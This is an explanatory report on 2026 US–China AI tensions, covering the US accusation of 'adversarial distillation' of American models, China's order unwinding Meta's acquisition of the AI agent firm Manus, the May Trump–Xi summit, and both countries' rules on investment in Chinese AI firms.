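# US–China AI tensions around the Manus block and the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit

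## What happened between the two countries in April and May 2026?

In April 2026 two disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) intensified between the United States and China as their presidents prepared to meet. On 23 April the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. On 27 April China's state planning agency ordered the reversal of the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders and a base in Singapore. President Donald Trump then flew to Beijing for talks with President Xi Jinping on 14 and 15 May. The visit gave both governments a chance to build on a trade truce the two men had made the previous autumn.

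### The truce and the postponed visit

Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The two governments had spent much of that year raising tariffs on each other's goods. *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* (Terzer, 2026) puts the mutual tariffs at 145% at their peak. Both sides had also widened their export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before supplying certain goods or technology abroad. China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals, left American chipmakers and aerospace companies short of supplies (Reuters, 2026). In Brookings' *What will happen when Trump meets Xi?* (2026), Ryan Hass thought both leaders had concluded from 2025 that each could harm the other, but not without suffering painful retaliation.

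*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a White House fact sheet from the start of November, gives the American account of the terms. China would suspend the rare-earth controls announced on 9 October and the retaliatory tariffs announced since March, and would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain. It would also buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years. In return, the United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points, keep a further set of higher tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026, and suspend for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to the affiliates of certain organisations on US government lists. None of these commitments concerned AI models.

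The American suspensions therefore had an end date, and the truce was due to lapse in November 2026. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two governments extended the truce by two months in September 2026.

Trump was originally going to visit Beijing from 31 March to 2 April (The Annapurna Express, *Trump to visit Xi Jinping in China on May 14 and 15*), but the war with Iran delayed the trip. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Middle East's oil travels. Trump pressed China and other powers to send warships to secure the strait, and at one point indicated that his travel plans depended on Beijing's response (Madhani, 2026, *After delay due to Iran war, Trump will travel to Beijing*). He then postponed the trip, saying that he needed to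 be in Washington during the war. On 25 March the White House announced the new dates, 14 and 15 May. In a post quoted in eNCA's *Trump's Beijing trip rescheduled for May, after Iran delay*, Trump gave the military operation in Iran as the reason for the change.

If the summit had not been delayed, Trump would have left Beijing three weeks before the White House made its accusation, and the Manus order would also have come after the summit.

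### The sequence

- 15 April: Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, numbered H.R. 8283, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would set up a process for identifying and punishing foreign organisations that extract the capabilities of American AI models without permission.

- 22 April: The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It was one of 22 bills before the committee that day, most of them about export controls. The committee's vote sent the bill on to the full House and did not make it law.

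- 23 April: The White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another; the adjective is the US government's label for doing so at scale, without permission and by deception. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) confirms the date, a Thursday, although The Next Web put the memorandum on the Wednesday.

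- 24 April: The State Department sent a cable to American diplomatic posts around the world, telling staff to raise the matter with foreign governments. Reuters saw the cable, and its account appeared in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The cable mentioned a separate message, sent to Beijing "for raising with China". Those words describe an instruction to diplomats, and they do not establish that anyone had yet delivered the complaint.

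- 27 April: China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) announced a decision to prohibit the foreign acquisition of Manus and to order the parties to revoke the deal. The official English text, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is a single sentence and gives no reasons.

- 29 April: Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for self-reliance in AI in a speech in the city of Fuzhou. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026) is the official report of it.

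- 13–15 May: Trump visited Beijing. He landed on the 13th, met Xi on the 14th and 15th, and flew home on the 15th. No American president had visited China since his own trip in 2017.

### The parties

Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum of 23 April, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and is the president's chief adviser on science and technology. The NDRC, China's top planning agency, houses the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. That office made the decision on Manus.

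Meta, the California-based owner of Facebook and Instagram, had announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, which sells a general-purpose AI agent. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) calls the deal a rare case of a big American technology group buying an AI company with strong links to China. Manus's parent before the sale was a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect, but the business grew out of firms that had registered in Beijing several years earlier.

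The other companies are part of the dispute about copying. In February 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, told US lawmakers that the Chinese startup DeepSeek had been distilling American models. That month Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude chatbot, made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi chatbot) and the Chinese AI developer MiniMax. The State Department's cable mentioned all three. DeepSeek had unsettled US stock markets in 2025 by releasing a model that could compete with the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. On the day of the cable, it released a preview of its next model, V4, which it had adapted to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

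### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The White House's complaint was about frontier models that American companies keep closed. These companies mainly protect the models' weights, the very large set of numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. H.R. 8283 describes a closed model as one whose owner keeps the weights and other key technical information private, sets the terms of use, and gives the public access only through an interface the owner controls, so that nobody can run the model on their own machines without specific authorisation.

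Software developers usually access a model through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends a query over the internet to the AI company's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The customer never receives the weights, but anyone who can send queries can collect the answers, which makes distillation possible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes the attacks as millions of such queries, from which the sender builds a training dataset.

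The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot take back the copies. DeepSeek's models are among the most popular on international platforms that host open-weight models, and American companies also build on Chinese ones. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that its latest product was based on an open model from Moonshot AI. Technology was therefore moving in both directions between the two countries, some of it with the owner's permission.

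An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions on a computer with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Manus's agent could write an app, research a market or prepare a quarterly budget. In the spring of 2026, the large American companies were racing to develop such products, which was a large part of why Meta was interested in Manus.

Export controls had caused friction between the two countries for years. In the weeks before the summit, the H200 was discussed more often than any other controlled item. It is an advanced AI chip from the American company Nvidia, though not its best. The Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China under conditions, but on 22 April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that none had shipped yet.

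The Entity List is a narrower instrument, a list of foreign organisations maintained by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies need a licence to export to anyone on it, and the bureau usually refuses, so being listed can cut a firm off from American chips and software. Under H.R. 8283, a committee of government agencies would vote on whether to add companies that officials had found to be extracting American models or selling the fraudulent accounts that make extraction possible. The president could also freeze those companies' property in the United States.

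### What people expected of the summit

Before the visit, officials and analysts mostly expected it to steady relations and do little else. China's Foreign Ministry said on 11 May that it wanted to expand cooperation, manage differences and bring "greater stability and certainty" to a turbulent world (Malay Mail, 2026). An American official quoted in the same article expected talks on new bodies to coordinate trade and investment, and cooperation in agriculture, aerospace and energy. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026), published the day Trump landed, reduced the American list to three items: continued supplies of rare earths, a "board of trade" for goods that raise no security concerns, and Chinese promises to buy American products.

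Edgard Kagan, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicted a "relatively modest step toward greater stability and predictability" in CSIS's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing* (2026). He thought China most wanted clarity on tariffs. MERICS, a German research institute on China, judged that Beijing would count even a marginal deal as a victory if it prevented escalation, because Xi needed time to overcome American chokeholds on Chinese technology and to modernise the armed forces. Hass thought Trump also wanted time and would use it to make the United States less dependent on Chinese rare earths.

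AI was a minor part of this agenda. Kagan listed a framework for further talks on AI risk and safety only among topics that "may" come up. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who studies Chinese technology, pointed out that the two governments hardly spoke officially about AI and hoped the presidents would at least open a channel.

The White House memorandum arrived three weeks before the talks. *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Global News, warned that the memorandum threatened to strain relations and raise tensions in a technology contest that the October truce had calmed. Axios also thought it could complicate the visit. Part of the risk was that a White House office had publicly accused Chinese organisations of large-scale theft while the president was preparing to visit China. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations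 baseless. Kagan believed that Beijing hoped to use meetings between the leaders to sideline those in the administration who wanted a harder line, and the memorandum is unlikely to have encouraged that hope.

Kratsios wrote that the administration would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He imposed no penalty, but if officials later put a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, they would be adding export restrictions during a truce in which Washington had agreed to suspend some. Washington had also just accused China of stealing American AI, and Reuters said this made it less clear whether it would let the Nvidia chips go to Chinese companies.

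The memorandum was one of several things that could have disturbed the calm, and not clearly the most serious. Jonathan Czin, also writing for Brookings, was more concerned about tariffs. In February the US Supreme Court had ruled that many of Trump's tariffs were unlawful, and the administration was looking for ways to rebuild them. Beijing could treat a return to the old levels as a breach of the truce. Czin described the relationship as fragile, resting more on an absence of friction than on any shared programme.

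Kyle Chan told the Associated Press that it was hard to tell how far the House bill would get, because Trump might not want to "rock the boat" with Xi before the visit.

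## What was Manus, and how did China undo its sale to Meta?

### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, set up his first company in the Chinese city of Wuhan around 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers wrote the early version of Manus, was founded in April 2022, and Xiao still held 28% of it in early 2025. Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. was set up in Singapore around 2023. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, which analyzes the deal from a Chinese disputes lawyer's standpoint, gives these details. By these dates, the Singapore company is about two years older than the product, so the founders did not create it for the sale to Meta.

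Manus launched around 6 March 2025, by invitation only. Resellers pushed the price of an invitation up to 100,000 yuan, according to *Manus漂流记* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Chinese state media hailed the company as "the next DeepSeek", according to IndraStra's *The End of ‘Singapore-Washing’?* (2026).

The agent plans the steps of a task and uses other software to carry them out. By Manus's own count in December 2025, it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) and created over 80 million virtual computers. The company did not build its own AI model, and its software runs on existing Western language models, according to Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Manus was selling the software that plans and coordinates the work, along with its team and its customers.

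Manus's early investors included Tencent, the Chinese internet group, which invested in November 2024 in a round that valued the company at $85 million, according to Huxiu. In the spring of 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million round, and one of its partners joined the board. Press reports put the company's value at about $500 million by then, but Manus never confirmed the figure.

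Manus then left China. Crellin says it closed its Chinese offices in July 2025. Huxiu says it also cut its staff in China from more than 120 to about 40, blocked visitors from Chinese internet addresses and emptied its Chinese-language social media accounts. CnTechPost's *China blocks Facebook parent Meta's takeover of AI startup Manus* dates the transfer of the core staff to the end of the year, but most accounts place it in the summer. In Crellin's reading, the move let Manus get round both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese rules that made it hard for AI startups to send intellectual property and capital abroad.

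### The sale

In December 2025 Manus announced that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, eight months after it began selling the product. It had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta.

Neither company published a price. Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report of more than $2 billion, and Chambers cites an estimate of $2.5 billion. Most later accounts use $2 billion. Even at that figure, it was Meta's third-largest acquisition, after WhatsApp and Scale AI, according to CnTechPost. According to Huxiu, the negotiations took about ten days from first contact to signature, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally pushed them along.

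Meta promised that no Chinese ownership interests would remain and that Manus would stop offering its services in China. Those promises addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but Beijing could see them quite differently. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says of such deals in general that when a company cuts its ties to the Chinese market to satisfy American rules, Chinese regulators may take the same steps as evidence that someone is extracting technology from China.

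The sale had already gone through when China ordered it undone, though several news reports in April described China as blocking a "planned" acquisition. On the day of the order, Chan and colleagues found that Manus's website described the company as part of Meta, and Manus later told users that Meta had acquired it on 29 December 2025. China was therefore ordering the two companies to separate businesses they had been combining for four months.

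### The review and the exit bans

Accounts differ on who opened the Chinese inquiry. Morgan Lewis attributes the security review to the NDRC, while RSIS (2026), a Singapore think tank, traces the case to an investigation that the Ministry of Commerce announced in January. The ministry took the first public step on 8 January 2026, a date given by both Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* and Chambers.

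The ministry announced an assessment, with other departments, of whether the deal complied with Chinese law. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) lists export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment among the subjects of the assessment; Chambers adds cross-border data transfers and cross-border mergers. The ministry did not find that anyone had broken these rules. The security review that ended in the ban was a separate procedure, and the order gives no start date for it. The two procedures are easy to confuse because the ministry and the NDRC jointly lead the office that conducts security reviews.

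According to Chambers's summary of a late March Wall Street Journal report, officials interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being, but did not formally ban them from leaving. IndraStra names the two as Xiao Hong and his co-founder Ji Yichao. Many outlets called this an exit ban, and NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) refers to Beijing restricting the two men from leaving.

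No Chinese authority has confirmed even that much. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the matter on 26 March, according to a headline listed in *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, and the Ministry of Commerce gave the same answer on 2 April. The evidence for the restriction therefore comes from press reports. But official advice to stay may have worked much like a ban for two founders whose company was under investigation.

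The order came on 27 April. It does not name Meta or any other party, and it refers to the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project", a word that later mattered in the legal argument. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the order was the first prohibition the review body had made public.

Meta responded that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". The second remark treated the matter as still open, but under Article 35 of China's Foreign Investment Law, a security review decision is final. The parties cannot ask the government to reconsider it or challenge it in court.

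Chambers suspects that the ban was less abrupt than it looked, because the rules let the parties consult officials, change their plans or accept conditions before a decision. On that view, the parties probably failed to persuade the regulator or could not agree on terms. This is an inference from how the procedure is meant to work, as the published order does not show whether any such talks took place.

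### The legal basis

China acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce issued the measures in December 2020, and they took effect on 18 January 2021. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations collection of national investment laws, includes an English text.

The Measures cover foreign investment that affects or may affect national security. Article 2 defines foreign investment as activity that foreign investors conduct "directly or indirectly" within China. It lists new projects and enterprises, purchases of the equity or assets of a domestic enterprise, and investment "through other means".

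Article 4 requires foreign investors to file before making any investment in or around the defence industry. They must also file before investing in certain civilian fields, including important information technology, internet products and key technologies, but only if they would gain actual control. A stake above 50% counts as control. So does a smaller stake with enough votes to sway the board or the shareholders, or any other arrangement that gives the investor significant influence over a firm's business decisions, staff, finances or technology. Meta bought all of Manus, so the deal easily met the control test if Manus counted as a Chinese business in one of these fields.

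A filing then passes through up to three stages:

- The office has 15 working days to decide whether the investment needs a review at all.
- A general review takes up to 30 working days. Most harmless deals should end here.
- If the office still sees a possible threat, it opens a special review of up to 60 working days, which it may extend. It can then clear the investment, clear it with conditions or prohibit it.

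The parties cannot go ahead while they wait, and time they spend supplying extra documents does not count toward the limit. Morgan Lewis puts the maximum for the two reviews at about 150 working days, or roughly seven months. The ban came fewer than 80 working days after the commerce ministry's announcement in January, so the office did not need the maximum time.

Under Article 12, if the office prohibits an investment that has already been made, the parties must dispose of the equity or assets within a time limit and take any other steps needed to restore the previous situation. Under Article 16, the office orders investors who failed to make a required filing to do so, and can order them to undo the investment if they refuse. The Measures do not set fines, but a party that breaks the filing rules gets a bad entry in the national credit system, along with penalties under other rules.

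Neither the order nor Meta's statement shows whether Meta or Manus ever filed. If Article 4 covered the deal, they had to file before closing it, and a failure to do so would be the clearest way Meta's claim to have complied with the law could be wrong. But the office did not need to find a filing violation, because its test is whether an investment affects national security. RSIS describes the two sides as arguing past each other, Meta about commercial law and Beijing about the transfer of strategic capability.

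Morgan Lewis gives two practical reasons why Chinese regulators did not rely on export controls, even though these might seem the more natural way to stop technology from leaving a country. First, China's catalogue of controlled technologies has no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. The closest entry covers recommendation algorithms and, according to Chambers, speech and AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Second, export controls give regulators no power to reverse a completed sale.

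### Jurisdiction over a Singapore company

Meta was American and Manus was Singaporean, so on paper the sale involved no foreign investment in China. How could a Chinese office prohibit it?

Chambers reconstructs the likely reasoning. Engineers in China did the early research at a Beijing company in which the founder held a large stake. The team, technology and product then moved to Singapore largely intact. If the review covers the Manus project rather than the shares of one Singapore company, the move changed little except the project's location, and its origins give China a territorial connection. The words "directly or indirectly" in Article 2 then allow the office to treat an offshore purchase as an indirect investment in something Chinese. On this account, Meta's purchase prompted the review, but the earlier activity in China provided the legal basis. Morgan Lewis similarly concludes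 that the NDRC gave more weight to where the technology came from than to who owned it on paper.

This reasoning has serious gaps. Article 2 still requires an investment "within the territory" of China, and its clause on acquisitions refers to a domestic enterprise. According to Morgan Lewis, Manus's original Chinese entity no longer existed by the time of the sale. If so, it is hard to identify the domestic enterprise that Meta acquired, even indirectly, and the office would have to rely on the catch-all clause about "other means" or on a very broad definition of a project. Chambers, though sympathetic to the result, concedes that the decision does not identify the statutory link between Manus's Chinese past and a foreign investment review. The order also states no limit, so a founder who left China five years ago with an idea and two colleagues cannot tell from it whether the same rule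 would apply to a sale today.

Other governments have also reached across borders to stop deals. In 2001 the European Commission prohibited a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effects on the European market. In 2020 the United States ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to give up the American business of TikTok, a video app that had grown partly out of a purchase ByteDance made in 2017. Chambers compares both cases with Manus, and the TikTok comparison shows two weaknesses in China's position. ByteDance had bought an American business with American users, so its link to the United States was far more explicit than Manus's remaining link to China. The later American law that forced a sale was also accompanied by a published congressional report and reviewed by the Supreme Court, whereas the owners of Manus received one sentence from the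 Chinese government and had no appeal.

Singapore did not contest the order. In February, a member of parliament had asked whether the country's competition authority was reviewing the sale. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and trade minister, replied that Singapore lets companies decide whether to notify the authority of a merger (*Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition*, 2026). His *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* states the government's general principle that a country may pass laws about conduct abroad, but would breach Singapore's sovereignty by enforcing them in Singapore without its consent.

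Singapore's government first commented publicly on the Manus order only on 6 July. Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, told a forum that China's intervention had not violated local laws, as Caixin Global's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026) reported. His statement is consistent with Gan's principle as long as China never acted in Singapore.

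Meta chose to comply with China's order to undo the sale, so the legal argument about jurisdiction was never tested. Morgan Lewis argues that the force of such an order depends on what the parties still have in China: the buyer's revenue and suppliers, the founders' families, and any remaining staff and customers. Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertising sales in China, and Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* suggests it may have been reluctant to risk that money. Two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave the country. A buyer with no Chinese income and founders with no remaining ties to the country could perhaps have ignored the order.

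### Undoing the sale

Meta began the separation at the start of June 2026 by barring Manus staff from its internal data and stopping its own employees from using Manus's tools on internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on a company memo in which Meta told staff to move existing projects to its own systems and described the process as "sunsetting" Manus.

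In early June the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. Within days, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reported a larger plan in which early investors would pay $2 billion. They included Tencent and two venture capital firms, ZhenFund and HSG (formerly Sequoia China). By July Tencent was negotiating to become the largest shareholder, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026). Huxiu explained that the buyers had to raise new money because the early investors had already passed their profits from the sale on to their own backers.

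On 12 August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported, citing a person close to Manus, that the three investors and other former shareholders had bought the shares back for $2 billion. The original price also came from press reports. If both figures are right, Meta got back roughly what it had paid.

Manus then announced in *A Note to Our Users* (11 August 2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta bought the company. The deletion ran over 23 and 24 August, and the affected users lost access for those two days. They could download a backup beforehand and restore it from 25 August. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* lists what users could lose: account details, subscription records, tasks, the work Manus had produced, and permissions to connect to other services.

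Deleting the data makes more sense as a legal break than as a way to protect it, because users may put it back two days later. After the break, an independent Manus holds the data because its users supplied it again, not because it inherited the files from a subsidiary of Meta. The notice attributes the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions" but does not name them, so it is unclear whether the deletion carried out the Chinese order or satisfied privacy rules in some other country.

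Manus became independent on 1 September, with its three founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, in charge again. It released version 2.0 of its agent on 28 September. On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as participants.

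*AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the reported valuation as $4 billion. TMTPost's *Manus重新独立，Agent之战换了打法* shows that press reports of the talks included the new money in that figure. Without it, investors valued the business at about $3.5 billion, three-quarters more than the former shareholders had reportedly paid Meta weeks earlier.

One explanation for the gap is that Meta had to sell. Huxiu offers another. Manus's annual revenue had grown from $100 million to a reported $400–500 million under Meta, but some of that came through Meta's own advertising tools and might disappear once the companies separated. This gave a buyer in July good reason to pay less. The October price suggests that the new investors were less worried about losing that revenue or saw enough promise in the rest of the business.

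Manus's ownership did not return to what it had been, although Article 12 calls for that. Benchmark, the American firm that led the 2025 round, is not among the buyers Caixin names or the October investors in AsiaOne's account. According to The Information, Manus has considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China so that it could sell shares in Hong Kong, though a person familiar with the matter said it would not start that process before 2027. Manus, which moved to Singapore to attract American money, may end up more closely tied to China than it was before Meta bought it.

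### What the order could not reverse

Meta had five months with Manus before it closed off its systems, including about five weeks after the order. Any knowledge Meta gained in that time is harder to undo than a transfer of shares or files.

Within seven weeks, Meta had built Manus into Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to run ads on its platforms, Huxiu reports. More than ten million advertisers could then ask the agent in ordinary language to study competitors, spot anomalies or write reports. Meta next turned to WhatsApp Business and Instagram. In June it launched its own product, Meta Business Agent, with a press release that did not mention Manus.

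Whether Meta copied any of Manus's code is unknown, and the two companies have not published how they divided patents or technology. Huxiu argues that even without copying, Meta learned from running the agent for its own advertisers which tasks they want done and how to deliver them inside a very large platform. A regulator cannot make Meta's employees forget this. The same difficulty applies to teams and systems the companies had already merged, as Chambers points out, and to any data they had shared.

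How much China lost depends on what was worth protecting. Manus ran on Western language models, so Meta gained experience with its planning software and the people who wrote it, but not a Chinese model. With the order, China recovered the team and the company and stopped Meta from learning more from them.

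## How do Beijing and Washington restrict American investment in Chinese AI firms?

Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI firms through a published rule that binds the investor, while Beijing, according to press reports, does so through a private instruction to the company receiving the money. When the American venture capital firm Benchmark led Manus's funding round in 2025, it had to decide whether American law allowed the investment. A fund making the same investment a year later might also have needed Beijing's permission.

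### The American rules since January 2025

In August 2023 President Joe Biden ordered limits on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. The Treasury carried out the order through its Outbound Investment Security Program, which took effect on 2 January 2025. *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the Treasury's proposal to replace the first rules, describes the concern that American investment often brings "intangible benefits" that help a company succeed, in addition to money. A venture capital firm, for instance, may advise the founders and introduce them to customers and engineers.

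The programme covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. For AI, the rules depend on what the Chinese company's systems are for and how much computing power went into training them:

- Banned: investment in a company that develops AI exclusively for certain purposes, such as military use or mass surveillance, or that intends its AI for them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Restrictions on Investments in China to Be Imposed Jan. 2* sets out this test. A ban also applies if training took more than a set amount of computing power.
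- Allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury: investment in a company whose AI has a military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use but falls short of the test for a ban. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Creating U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) adds AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots. A lower threshold of computing power also triggers the duty to notify.
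- Unrestricted: other AI investments.

A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), has its principal place of business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese people or organisations. The rules can also cover a foreign parent company if its Chinese businesses account for 50% or more of its revenue, net income, operating expenses or capital spending, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

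Investors must work out which category a deal belongs to and risk a penalty for getting it wrong, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Long-Awaited U.S. Outbound Investment Regime Published, Will Become Effective January 2, 2025* explains. The Treasury does not approve investments one by one, and there is no official list of the Chinese companies concerned. According to Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule Regulating Outbound Investment to Protect National Security*, investors must identify them through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry".

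### Benchmark's investment in Manus

Benchmark invested in Manus within four months of the programme's start without first notifying the Treasury. Several American law firms had advised it that the rules did not apply, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). The lawyers argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds products on other firms' AI models, and so was not developing its own AI. They also argued that it was not technically Chinese. Its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, its employees worked in four countries, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China.

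The argument about models was the stronger of the two. Manus's agent was a general office tool that did not plainly fit any of the listed purposes. That left the computing-power test, and Manus had not trained the models it used. However, it did fine-tune some of them, which means training them further for its own tasks. Its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had also written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", which gave critics a reason to think the company was advancing AI itself. The argument about nationality was weaker because the rules also depend on where a company does business, and Manus still had most of its staff in China that spring.

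After people in the technology industry criticised the deal, the Treasury asked Benchmark whether the rules covered the investment and, if not, why not. Semafor reported this on 9 May 2025, citing anonymous sources, and Benchmark and the Treasury declined to comment. A week later, Foreign Investment Watch's *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025) reported that officials were also asking other venture capital and private equity firms how they had considered the rules before investing. The inquiry to Benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the Treasury thought the firm had broken the law. The department has announced no finding or penalty.

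Republican senators portrayed Benchmark's investment in Manus as help for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). Delian Asparouhov, a partner at the rival venture capital firm Founders Fund, told Bloomberg Law, "You're just investing into your enemy."

### The ban proposed in October 2026

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the restricted technologies, and extends the programme to countries such as Russia and Iran. It gives the Treasury 450 days to write new rules, and the existing rules apply until then, as Dechert explains.

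The Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026. It would bar Americans from investing in any Chinese company that develops AI and remove their current option of investing and notifying the department, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The ban would not be limited to unusually powerful systems. The draft calls AI "super intelligence systems" because Trump renamed it by executive order in September, as Stan explains in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026).

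In Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud explain that the draft drops the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one number to identify the advanced models. The draft's definition covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots and self-driving vehicles. Benchmark's lawyers could not have argued that Manus fell outside that definition because it was only a wrapper.

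A Cayman Islands registration would not have helped much either, because the draft covers any company whose management a Chinese citizen or organisation can direct. It also considers where a company mainly operates, regardless of its formal headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks this is probably meant to prevent a "Manus 2.0". Rhodium says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved to Singapore, but the department had contacted Benchmark about two months before the staff moved.

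The Treasury's proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial ones, including stock purchases, according to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The Treasury is taking public comments until 7 December 2026, and the act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

### What China told its companies

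On 24 April 2026, three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology firms to refuse American capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and they dated the instructions to "recent weeks". They gave details about three companies:

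- Moonshot AI received the guidance from the NDRC, according to one person.
- StepFun, a Shanghai developer of AI models, received similar instructions, according to another.
- ByteDance was a different case. Regulators had decided that it should not approve sales of existing shares to American investors without the government's permission. Reuters at first wrote that they had told ByteDance so, and then issued a correction.

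Nobody has published a rule to this effect. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce did not answer Bloomberg's questions, and Reuters said in *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify the story.

The reported requirement goes further than China's published security review rules, which require investors in civilian fields to file only if they would gain control of the company. Venture capital firms usually buy minority stakes, so requiring approval for all American investment would cover deals that don't require a filing under those rules.

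On 22 May, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao responded, telling reporters, "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment" (Reuters, *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*). Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm national security. Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*, also quotes Li as promising that China's door to the world "will only be more open".

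This does not quite contradict Bloomberg, which had reported that companies needed approval, not that they faced a complete ban. A company that needs approval can still take foreign money. Li did not say whether companies needed it, so officials have neither confirmed the instruction nor clearly ruled it out. Bloomberg's account is plausible because it names the companies and had separate sources for Moonshot and StepFun, but it is one news organisation's reporting from unnamed sources.

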